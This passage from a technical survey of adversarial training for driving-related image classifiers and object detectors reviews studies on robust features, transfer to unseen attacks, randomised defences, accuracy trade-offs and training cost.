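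### Robust and non-robust features

Another reason why adversarial training needs more data may be that it discards part of the information in every image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

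$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

The shape of a stop sign is probably a robust feature. A faint texture that predicts the class equally well is useful but non-robust if an attacker can reverse it with small pixel changes. Standard training rewards a model equally for using either feature.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features help networks classify ordinary images. They altered photographs slightly so that a standard network mistook each one for another class, then labelled each photograph with that wrong class. The training set looks entirely mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it classified normal test images well, so the faint changes must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs. This supports the earlier objection to the coverage argument, that more ordinary data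 can teach a network to rely more on fragile but genuine cues.

They also built a "robustified" training set, which keeps mainly the robust features. For each original image, they took an unrelated image and changed it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it in nearly the same way as to the original. They gave the new image the original's label. Standard training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they repeated the procedure with a standard network instead, the classifier had almost no robustness.

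Changing the data can therefore make standard training produce a robust classifier. But the developer still needs adversarial training, and enough data for it, because the procedure starts from an adversarially trained network.

### An off-road test with 1,442 images

Deoli, Vierling and colleagues applied this idea to driving in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks* (2024). They merged two off-road datasets into one with 1,442 images and ten classes, and used 794 of the images for training. They tested two segmentation networks, U-Net and LinkNet, and scored them by overlap on a scale from 0 to 1.

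Before any attack, both networks scored 0.69 on the validation images. The table gives their scores on the test images under two PGD attacks, one limiting the Euclidean length of the whole change and the other limiting the change to each pixel:

| Training | U-Net, Euclidean | U-Net, per pixel | LinkNet, Euclidean | LinkNet, per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
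| Adversarial, Euclidean | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial, per pixel | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Training on Euclidean attacks helped U-Net a great deal and helped LinkNet against the per-pixel attack. Training on per-pixel attacks helped U-Net, but LinkNet did no better against the per-pixel attack than it did without a defence, and slightly worse against the Euclidean attack.

Some of these scores are hard to believe. Deoli and colleagues list the same budget, 10, for both attacks but don't give the pixel scale. With equal budgets, the per-pixel attack can make every change that the Euclidean one can, and many more, so it should do at least as much damage. Yet three of the four defended networks scored higher under it. The attacks work by raising the loss, which did rise as expected, so this may be partly due to a mismatch between loss and overlap. Deoli and colleagues also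 warn that the predicted maps looked worse than one would expect from the scores.

For the final treatment, Deoli and colleagues used the adversarially trained networks to robustify the training images, then trained new networks on those images with standard training. On unaltered validation images, the new networks scored between 0.57 and 0.60, about a tenth lower than the original networks. They give no scores for the new networks under attack, so it is unclear whether the robustified images made the networks more robust.

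Deoli and colleagues suggest that their results were weak because the classes were too ambiguous and because they lacked a large, varied dataset, citing Schmidt and colleagues for the second point. The second explanation is a conjecture, because they did not vary the size or variety of the training set. The method may also fit segmentation poorly. Ilyas and colleagues gave each image a single label, but a segmentation network must label every pixel correctly, and traces of the unrelated starting image could blur the boundaries between grass, track and trees. Repeating the whole procedure on a quarter, a half and all of the training images, and attacking every resulting network, would test whether the amount of data was the problem. Comparing equally large training sets, one from a single forest and one from many places and seasons, would test the effect of variety.

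## Does the protection hold against attacks the model was not trained on?

A carmaker has to choose its training attacks before it knows what an attacker will do. If adversarial training protects a detector only against those attacks, an attacker can evade it with a different method, and the carmaker has to retrain the detector whenever a new attack is discovered. Researchers disagree about how well adversarial training protects against attacks the model was not trained on.

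Some results from earlier sections are encouraging. The SSD detector that Lébé and colleagues adversarially trained resisted most attacks with unfamiliar aims about as well as the ones used in training. But all the attacks had the same budget, so only the attacker's aim was new. *PBCAT* provides slightly broader evidence, since its detectors also resisted patterned clothing.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

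In February 2026, Winter and colleagues at the French research organisation CEA published a benchmark with attacks that differ much more. They copied YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detectors trained on MS-COCO, and fine-tuned each copy on Pascal VOC photographs altered by a single attack. They then tested each copy on VOC test photographs against every attack in the benchmark.

This is a simplified form of adversarial training, because each training photograph had one attacked version, apparently computed in advance. Regenerating the attacks during training would have been very slow. The OSFD attack takes 44 seconds per image, or about two and a half days on one graphics processor for VOC's roughly 5,000 training photographs. Repeating it for each of YOLOv3's 50 passes through the data would take about four months.

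All four attacks change the whole image. CAA and EBAD are designed to make the detector mislabel objects, and CAA also uses information about which objects usually appear together. OSFD distorts the internal features that the detector relies on, so the detector may miss objects, mislabel them or detect ones that aren't there. PhantomSponges adds the same pattern to every image to produce false detections. Winter and colleagues included no attack designed purely to hide objects, because they found no recent one with public code. This is a serious gap for driving, where missing a pedestrian matters more than most other errors.

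The table shows YOLOv3's mAP, with CAA and EBAD at their strongest settings:

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original detector) | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean photographs | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
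| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

The protection partly carries over to attacks the model was not trained on. Under OSFD, training on OSFD itself raises the score by 61 points over clean fine-tuning, while training on CAA or EBAD raises it by 45 or 41 points, about 70% of that gain. For Faster R-CNN, only about half of the gain carries over. It scored 3.6 under OSFD after clean fine-tuning, 67.4 after training on OSFD, and 38.0 or 33.7 after training on CAA or EBAD.

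Protection carries over better between attacks with the same aim. Training YOLOv3 on CAA gave 86% of the attainable gain against EBAD, the other mislabelling attack, while training on OSFD gave 67%. Training on PhantomSponges gives little protection against other attacks, probably because a detector can learn to ignore its single fixed pattern.

Winter and colleagues conclude that training on a weak attack does not protect against a stronger one. But OSFD is stronger only in its effect, and it changes the image less than EBAD does at its strongest setting. OSFD changes no pixel by more than 7 brightness steps, while that EBAD setting allows 50. Its changes are also smaller in Euclidean length and in a score that estimates how visible they are to a person. A developer therefore can't cover unknown attacks simply by allowing larger image changes during training.

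Training on a mix of two attacks worked better. With 75% OSFD images and 25% EBAD images, YOLOv3 came within about a point of the best single-attack result against each attack, and it scored 73.0 on clean images, less than three points below the original. It also did well against CAA, which was not in the mix, though CAA resembles EBAD. It gained only 3.5 points against PhantomSponges, which resembles neither attack in the mix, compared with 9.1 from training on PhantomSponges itself.

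The amount of attacked data matters most for unfamiliar attacks. Reducing the share of training images attacked with CAA from all to a quarter lowered the score under OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0 and raised clean mAP by two points. The same reduction in OSFD images lowered the score under OSFD by five points, from 69.1 to 64.1. Winter and colleagues recommend training entirely on attacked images. Their clean scores are too erratic to show exactly how much this reduces clean mAP. After OSFD training, YOLOv3 scored 74.1 on clean images when a quarter of the training images were attacked, 71.8 when half were and 73.5 when all were.

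### Stored attacks and recomputed ones

All these figures depend on how Winter and colleagues made the test images. They report testing the fine-tuned detectors against the same set of attacks as the original ones, but do not say whether they recomputed those attacks after fine-tuning. Some of the scores suggest that they reused the images.

The scores suggest that the attack images were not recomputed against the retrained detectors. A recomputed attack should rarely improve a detector's score, but the OSFD-trained YOLOv3 scored 73.9 under the weaker CAA setting and 73.5 on clean images, and the EBAD-trained one scored 70.0 under weak EBAD and 68.7 on clean images. The original YOLOv3 scored 6.6 mAP on OSFD images made with YOLOv3 and 22.4 on those made with Faster R-CNN. After OSFD training, it scored 69.1 and 69.8, a gap as small as one would expect if neither set had targeted the new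 weights.

Reused attack images could also explain why fine-tuning YOLOv3 on clean VOC photographs raised its score under weak EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute the rise to the closer match between the training and test photographs. If they are right, this is one of the largest robustness gains reported for a detector from clean data alone. But the clean score stayed at 75.8, so the closer match did not help on ordinary images. Fine-tuning may instead have changed the weights so that the stored attacks no longer fitted them.

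Another comparison in the benchmark shows how large that effect can be. An older attack called TOG cut one YOLOv3 from 78.7 mAP to 1.9, but the same attacked images cut a different implementation of YOLOv3, which had no defence, only from 75.8 to 59.5. OSFD transfers well between detectors, so changing the weights should do little to stop it, and clean fine-tuning gained less than two points against it. Recomputing EBAD against the fine-tuned detector would show which explanation is right.

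If the test images were stored, the benchmark's low scores are more reliable than its high ones. A CAA-trained detector that drops to 53.0 under old OSFD images would probably do worse against new ones. But the OSFD-trained detector's 69.1 does not show that it would resist an attacker who has its weights. The CIFAR-10 test by Mądry and colleagues showed that images computed for an undefended copy can make a defended model look far more robust than it is.

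Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they re-tested, which is a good reason to take this question seriously. Adversarial training has a better record than most defences. Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, the two that did not rely on making gradients unusable were both forms of adversarial training. Even so, testing against a fixed list of attacks shows only that those attacks fail, and someone who knows the defence can write a new attack.

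Defences that find a patch in the image and remove it have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues tested nine of them on eleven person detectors, using patches computed against the undefended detectors. The best, NutNet, raised average precision for people from 31% to 77% when averaged over attacks and detectors, with a worst result of 56%. Another, Zmask, averaged 57% but fell to 6% at worst. Patches that look like natural images were especially hard to remove. Zheng and colleagues found that this was because the defences had learned from other kinds of patch, and training them on a wider range improved average precision by about 15 points. Adaptive attacks still largely got past the defences, though complex or randomised defences held up relatively well.

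### Newer detector designs

The CEA benchmark also includes five undefended detectors that were used to make few or none of the attack images. OSFD images made with YOLOv3 reduced the mAP of FCOS, DETR, Mask R-CNN and YOLOX by between 84% and 93%, but reduced DINO's by only 27%. DINO's largest loss was 40%, from OSFD images made with Mask R-CNN, and no other kind of attack reduced its mAP by more than 5%.

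Winter and colleagues conclude too broadly that current attacks transfer poorly to detectors based on transformers, a newer type of network. Only the DINO results support this, and DINO also had the largest backbone. DETR is also based on transformers but lost about as much as the older designs, and Mask R-CNN lost 86% with a transformer backbone.

The benchmark included no direct attacks on DINO. In the road-sign tests by Hingun and colleagues, where the attacker had the model's weights, two large stickers defeated an undefended DINO on most signs. DINO's resistance to transferred noise is useful against an attacker who can't obtain the model, but it is not a substitute for adversarial training.

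### A different object or a different patch

Driving raises another form of the question. A developer might train on stickers over stop signs, and an attacker might put one on a car. Wu and colleagues tested this in August 2026 as part of their work on *AdROD*. They adversarially trained a small YOLO detector on stop-sign patches and then tested it on patches over other objects. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, where success means that the detector misses, mislabels or badly misplaces the object:

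| Target and patch | Undefended | Trained on stop-sign patches | *AdROD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (range over four attacks) | 37.5–85.1 | 9.3–19.0 | 15.3–21.8 |
| Traffic light, flush patch | 44.3 | 23.4 | 9.6 |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
| Car, patch in a fixed place | 91.3 | 61.4 | 24.7 |
| Car, patch placed freely | 86.8 | 50.4 | 28.8 |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5 | 67.6 | 17.2 |
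| Person, square patch | 58.7 | 64.6 | 8.8 |

Stop-sign training gave partial protection for traffic lights and cars but none for people. The square patch worked slightly better against the trained detector than against the undefended one. The attacker had computed all these patches on the undefended detector, so the failures show that the trained detector can be beaten even by patches that weren't designed for it. The protection for stop signs might not hold against patches computed on the trained detector.

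The protection also weakened when the object stayed the same but the kind of attack changed. Wu and colleagues covered whole stop signs with a semi-transparent pattern instead of a solid patch. At opacities up to 0.3, the detector trained on solid stop-sign patches did worse than *AdROD*, and a detector trained on patches over people did worse still. At higher opacities, every detector had trouble. A later section describes a similar failure with masks of a new colour.

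These comparisons are somewhat unfair to adversarial training, because each detector had trained on patches over only one kind of object, while a carmaker would train on all the important kinds together. That would remove the problem with cars and people, but not the problem with new kinds of patch.

### Changing the detector while the car drives

Wu and colleagues propose a defence that does not try to anticipate the attack. *AdROD* trains only on clean images and makes new detectors for each camera frame, so the attacker cannot know exactly which network a patch has to fool. To make one detector, it does the following:

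1. Draw a vector of random numbers.
2. Feed the vector to small generator networks, which produce two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ for each layer they change.
3. Add their product to the layer's original weights $\Theta$, giving $\Theta' = \Theta + BA$.
4. Use the same random vector to shuffle the pixels within every 4-by-4 block of the image, in a way that the new detector has learned to read.

In its full version, *AdROD* does this ten times per frame. Training rewards the generators for making detectors with dissimilar weights. The thin matrices keep the parameter count to about 10 million, whereas generating every weight directly would take 635 million.

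*AdROD* then has to combine the detections from its ten detectors. Keeping them all recovers hidden objects but adds false alarms, so the system uses disagreement between the detectors to tell the two apart. A patch rarely hides an object from all ten, so their confidence varies a lot around an attacked stop sign, whereas it tends to be similar for an ordinary false alarm. The system keeps confident detections and the few uncertain ones with the most disagreement, then adds those from the original detector.

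Both kinds of variation seem necessary. One stop-sign patch succeeded 72.8% of the time with no defence, 61.3% with varied weights only, 49.8% with shuffling only and 19.5% with both. Clean mAP on MS-COCO fell from 56.2 to 54.1, about the same as with adversarial training. The full version runs at only 5.4 frames per second on an in-car computer. A lighter version starts making new detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames. It runs at 68.7 frames per second normally and 13.9 under attack, but it cannot recover an object that the original detector never detected.

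*AdROD*'s protection varied with the conditions. In an outdoor test with a printed patch on a stop sign, the attack's success rate against the full version was 2.5%. In a separate test with another camera, where the sign looked smaller, it was 22% or 31%, depending on the patch, still far below the undefended detector's 72% and 76%.

Unlike the CEA benchmark, the *AdROD* tests include adaptive attacks. The attacker knew the generators but not the random numbers, and optimised a patch against the original detector together with a sample of generated ones. The success rate rose from 19.5% to 25.7% with two generated detectors in the sample, but fell to 15.3% with ten. Wu and colleagues take the fall as a sign that it is hard to find one patch that fools many detectors.

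It may also mean that the attack was too weak. The old patch would have succeeded 19.5% of the time, so the ten-detector attack clearly did not find the best patch available. Its patch fooled the original detector only 22% of the time, even though the optimisation included that detector. Athalye and colleagues broke randomised defences by averaging gradients over the randomness, which is what this attack attempts. Anyone considering relying on *AdROD* would first want to see the attack run for longer, with many settings, until further effort stopped improving it.

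### Average and worst-case protection

An attacker who can choose among methods will choose the one that works best, so a good average over many attacks can be misleading. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between average and worst-case performance for CIFAR-10 classifiers. They tested 16 trained defences against nine types of attack, including faint noise, colour shifts and small warps that move pixels. Each type was tested at 20 strengths, making 180 attacks in all. No model had seen more than about 12% of these attacks in training.

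Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracy would be hard to compare. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy under attack $P$ by the accuracy of a small network trained specifically on $P$:

$$\mathrm{CR}(P)=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of the model under }P}{\text{accuracy of the specialist under }P}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 40% accuracy under faint noise, where the specialist has 50%, and 2% under warping, where the specialist has 40%. The model's accuracy is then 80% of the specialist's under noise and 5% under warping. These ratios have a respectable average of 42.5%, even though an attacker who uses warping defeats the model almost every time.

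In Dai and colleagues' tests, the best average ratio was 67.8, and the best worst-case ratio, from a different model, was 3.3. Every model did worse than random guessing under at least one attack. Image warps were the hardest attacks to defend against. A sticker can't warp a whole image, so a carmaker could reasonably leave some of these attacks out, and the worst case for road signs may be better than these results suggest.

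Dai and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare a small network adversarially trained with and without a million generated images. The extra images clearly improved the average ratio but left the worst-case ratio about the same. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio. Larger networks generally did worse than smaller ones on unfamiliar attacks, possibly because they overfit to the attacks in training. These results are for 32-pixel images, but they suggest that the gains from data in the previous section, which researchers measured on the attack used in training, may not extend to the attack a model handles worst.

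### A test that could settle the dispute

None of these studies combines driving images, unfamiliar attacks and strong recomputed attacks. A decisive test would start with one detector design and a varied set of street scenes. Developers would train versions of the detector on clean images, on a much larger clean set, on one attack, on a mix of attacks, and with a changing set of detectors like *AdROD*'s, then freeze them all.

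A second team would attack the frozen versions with methods that no developer had used for training or for choosing settings. These should be different kinds of attack, such as a projected pattern or a patch beside the object, because changing only the strength of a familiar attack is too easy a test. The team would recompute each attack against each version, with full knowledge of the defence, until more computation no longer improved the attack. It should include attacks that hide pedestrians and signs, and report results for each kind of object.

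For each new attack, the team would also train a specialist detector to find out how much protection is possible. The useful figure is the share of that protection which a version achieves without having seen the attack:

$$\frac{\text{version's mAP}-\text{undefended mAP}}{\text{specialist's mAP}-\text{undefended mAP}}$$

A carmaker could reasonably treat adversarial training as general protection if the mixed-attack version kept this share above, say, 70% for every new attack. If the share fell close to zero for even one practical attack, the carmaker would have to treat it as protection against known attacks only. Testing the clean versions would also show whether broader data gives any protection once the attacker recomputes the attack. Each version would need several training runs, since differences of a point or two in the CEA benchmark could easily be due to chance.

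## What adversarial training costs in accuracy and computation

Nearly all the images that a car's camera records are unaltered, so any loss of clean accuracy affects every drive. The best measurements of this loss come from image classifiers. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took 186 adversarially trained classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard and compared them with standard ones. For 90 of them, Bunzel found the clean accuracy of a standard network with exactly the same design:

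| Images and attack budget | Models | Average loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 41 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 10 | 14.0 |

A typical standard network in the CIFAR-10 comparison classifies 96% of images correctly, so a loss of 7.9 points roughly triples its error rate, from 4% to 12%. The ImageNet figure is probably too low, because some of the standard scores come from older training recipes. For the detectors in earlier sections, the loss ranged from about two points of mAP in the CEA benchmark to 24 for Zhang and Wang. Choi and Tian gave no clean score for their defended KITTI detectors.

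Carmakers could reduce the loss of accuracy by collecting more images if it comes from having too few examples, but more data won't remove it if resisting attacks conflicts with reading ordinary images correctly.

### A proof that the two goals can conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and $d+1$ features:

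$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1)$$

The first feature is reliable, and $p$ might be 0.95. Each of the others is mostly noise, with a mean shifted slightly towards the label. If $\eta$ is 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time, but the sign of the average of 10,000 such features matches it 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the weak features can therefore be more accurate than one that uses only the reliable feature.

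An attacker who can shift each feature by $2\eta$, here 0.06, can make the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label, but that shift is far too small to change the sign of the reliable feature.

Two probabilities, averaged over the two labels, describe how any classifier behaves. Let $u$ be the probability that it contradicts both the reliable feature and the weak ones when they point to the same label. Let $v$ be the probability that it follows the reliable feature when they point to different labels. Without an attack, the weak features point to the correct label, so the classifier errs with probability $u$ when the reliable feature is right and $v$ when it is wrong. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

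$$p\,u+(1-p)\,v\le\delta$$

Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong label. The classifier is then correct with probability $v$ when the reliable feature is right and $u$ when it is wrong, which gives a robust accuracy of at most $p\,v+(1-p)\,u$. Solving the first inequality for $v$ and substituting gives

$$p\,v+(1-p)\,u\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta-\Big(\frac{p^2}{1-p}-(1-p)\Big)u\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

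The last step holds because the bracket cannot be negative when $p$ is at least one half.

With $p=0.95$ and $\delta=0.01$, the limit on accuracy under attack is 19%. The reliable feature is wrong in 5% of examples, but the classifier may make errors in only 1%, so it can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of the cases where the weak features disagree with it. Under attack, the weak features contradict the reliable feature in the 95% of examples where it is right, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack, so giving up four points of clean accuracy raises the limit from 19% to 95%. More data would not raise the limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

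### Do camera images fit the proof?

The proof assumes that a small change can make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of another. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that this does not hold for real images. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label, using the largest difference at any pixel. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set differed by 54 brightness steps out of 255, nearly seven times the usual attack limit of 8. After they removed three duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, its closest pair was three times the limit apart.

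They also proved that if images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can label every image correctly, even after any change of up to $r$, by choosing the class with the nearest member. On this view, current training methods cause the loss of clean accuracy.

But even if existing photographs are far apart, an attacked photograph may no longer show the same object. The conflict may be real for the CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid after an attack.

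Yang and colleagues did not test driving images. On a large speed-limit sign in daylight, the digits differ from the background by far more than 16 steps, so an attacker with a budget of 8 can't turn one number into another. On a distant sign in fog, the digits might be only ten steps darker than the background, so the attacker could nearly erase them and draw others just as dark. A sticker can cover the digits in any weather. The proof therefore probably applies to some hard images and to patch attacks, and much less to faint noise on clearly visible objects.

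### When more data narrows the gap

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, 2019) showed that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when the attack never changes the correct answer. In their artificial task, the inputs are almost always whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. The attacker can shift an input slightly, but not far enough to change what it rounds to.

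With few examples, standard training fits a straight line, which also works for whole numbers missing from the training set. Adversarial training has to keep the output flat around each training point, so it learns a staircase that is often wrong beyond the steps covered by the training set. More examples fill in the missing steps, so the gap in clean error shrinks and adversarial training eventually does better than standard training. Robust self-training adds 1,000 inputs labelled by the standard model and nearly closes the gap even with few labelled examples.

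The gap also shrank on CIFAR-10 as Raghunathan and colleagues enlarged the training set to its full 50,000 images, using perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. They extrapolate that enough data would close it. Experiments by Carmon and colleagues suggest this would take a great deal of data, since 500,000 extra images narrowed the gap only from roughly ten points to nearly seven.

Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, with adversarial training improving clean accuracy when training examples were few and reducing it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the result on handwritten digits to poor starting weights, and found no loss of accuracy with better ones. On CIFAR-10 they also saw a slight benefit with only about 100 images, so the accuracy gap there may first grow and then shrink as training images are added.

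The two theoretical results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the attack. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack destroys evidence that the most accurate classifier needs, so accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data. In the staircase task, the same predictor is best with and without an attack, but it is difficult to learn from few examples. A driving dataset could contain both cases. More data could remove the accuracy loss on clear signs but not on signs so faint that an attacker can redraw them.

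Adding correct training examples can make a model less accurate. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) explain why using linear regression in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. Suppose the correct output equals feature A, feature B is irrelevant, and both features are zero in the original training examples. Standard training then gives both a weight of zero. If one correct example is added in which A, B and the output all equal 1, the smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 for each feature, so the model relies partly on B. The average error rises if B's variance is more than three times A's. Unlabelled data would show how much each feature varies, and Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training, which uses such data, improves robustness without increasing clean error in noiseless linear regression.

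Better training methods can recover some accuracy too. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly without an attack, but only 83.5% of new ones. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In one SVHN experiment, this raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by less than two points. Robust accuracy rose by two to four points with TRADES but fell slightly with the other two robust training methods. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026), however, still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

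### Choosing the balance

TRADES, the training method that Carmon and colleagues used, lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* to address two kinds of error under attack. The model may misclassify the unaltered image, or it may classify that image correctly but change its prediction under an attack within the budget. The ordinary loss discourages the first error, and a penalty with weight $\beta$ discourages the second by penalising changes in the predicted probabilities under attack. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives standard training. A very large $\beta$ favours a network that makes the same prediction for every image, which no attack can change.

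Zhang and colleagues varied this weight for a small CIFAR-10 classifier, ResNet-18, with a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step attack:

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. If all errors mattered equally, $\beta=5$ would be better than $\beta=1$ only if attackers altered nearly half of all images. A car will rarely encounter an altered sign, so $\beta=5$ makes sense only if errors under attack are much more dangerous than ordinary ones.

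Mixing clean images into the training set has a similar effect. When Tsipras and colleagues made half of each CIFAR-10 batch clean, with a budget of 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7% and robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%. A newer method may offer a better trade-off. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained on several budgets at once, including zero, had 92.1% clean accuracy and 43.5% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was five points higher than that of TRADES with $\beta=1$, and its robust accuracy was about one point lower, though the two papers may have used attacks of different strength.

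### Which objects lose most

An average loss of a few points in clean accuracy could be spread evenly across objects or fall mostly on distant pedestrians and rare signs. No published measurement on driving data seems to break this loss down by object size, distance or rarity.

Indirect evidence from other images is mixed on whether adversarial training harms accuracy more for rare classes and small objects. In Bunzel's comparison, the loss is nearly twice as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class, which suggests that rare classes may suffer more, but it also has ten times as many classes to confuse. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) used adversarial examples as extra training data to improve clean accuracy on MS-COCO. Large and medium-sized objects gained most. Yet in its single-class detectors, doughnuts,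 with 1,585 images, gained 3.3 points, while people, with 66,808, gained 0.3. Li, Chen and Hu found very low scores for small objects, but those were scores under attack.

Overall accuracy can hide such losses, as Yang and colleagues warn. If a sign makes up 1% of the test images and accuracy on it falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. mAP would reveal the loss on a rare sign because it gives each class equal weight. But mAP could still hide a loss on wheelchair users if the dataset labels them only as pedestrians. Developers could check for these losses by comparing how many unaltered objects a standard detector and a defended one find at each distance, for each class and for important groups within a class.

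### Counting the computation

A standard weight update takes one forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient for the weights. Each step of a PGD attack needs another forward and backward pass to compute the gradient for the image, so an update with $K$ attack steps takes $K+1$ pairs of passes instead of one. The seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used make training about eight times as long. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) used 20 steps, which by the same count would turn two days of detector training into six weeks.

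"Free" adversarial training saves time by using each backward pass twice, to update the weights and to improve the attack, as *PBCAT* does. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, instead returned to a single FGSM step but started it from a random point within the budget. This takes two pairs of passes per update, so it should take about twice as long as standard training. They also used general methods for faster training, including lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The results are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

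| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven steps, original version | 87.3% | 45.8% | 4,966 |
| Seven steps, with the faster methods | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |
| "Free", original version | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
| "Free", with the faster methods | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| One step, with the faster methods | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, seven-step PGD training was 4.6 points more robust than one-step training. They conclude that one step is as effective as PGD training, which is true when compared with the original PGD result, but that result came from a different network and a weaker test. Most of the reduction in training time from 83 hours to 12 minutes came from changes other than the number of attack steps. When both versions used the faster methods, one-step training was a little under six times as fast as seven-step training.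 That still saves a lot of time for a carmaker that has to retrain a detector often.

### The sudden failure of one-step training

A network trained with one-step attacks can lose all its robustness within a few passes through the data, a failure researchers call catastrophic overfitting. When Wong and colleagues started the FGSM step from the unaltered image instead of a random point, the trained network had 85.2% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. Starting from a random point but taking too large a step also led to 0% accuracy under PGD.

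It is hard to predict when the collapse will happen. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), it came around the 13th pass through CIFAR-10. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), it came around the 30th, although a faster variant lasted until about the 180th. In both papers, accuracy under FGSM rose sharply as accuracy under PGD fell, so a developer who tested only with FGSM would think the defence had improved.

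*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) links the collapse to a sudden increase in the curvature of the loss, which makes FGSM ineffective. For example, the loss might be 0.5 at the clean image, rise to 3 halfway along the FGSM step and fall to 0.3 at the end. FGSM takes the whole step at once and produces a harmless image, so the model isn't trained on the high-loss image halfway. PGD finds that image because it takes smaller steps.

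Many detector defences, including those of Zhang and Wang and of Choi and Tian, use one-step training. *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that detectors trained this way scored better on both clean and attacked images when the budget was smaller, and suggests that catastrophic overfitting explains the poor results with larger budgets. Developers can stop training before this overfitting sets in, but in two of Wong and colleagues' tests doing so left a clean accuracy of only 71% and a robust accuracy of 39% or 40%. *ZeroGrad* (2021) proposes two remedies that need less computation, and says that earlier ones usually added training time, losing some of the time that one-step training saves.

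### Robust overfitting

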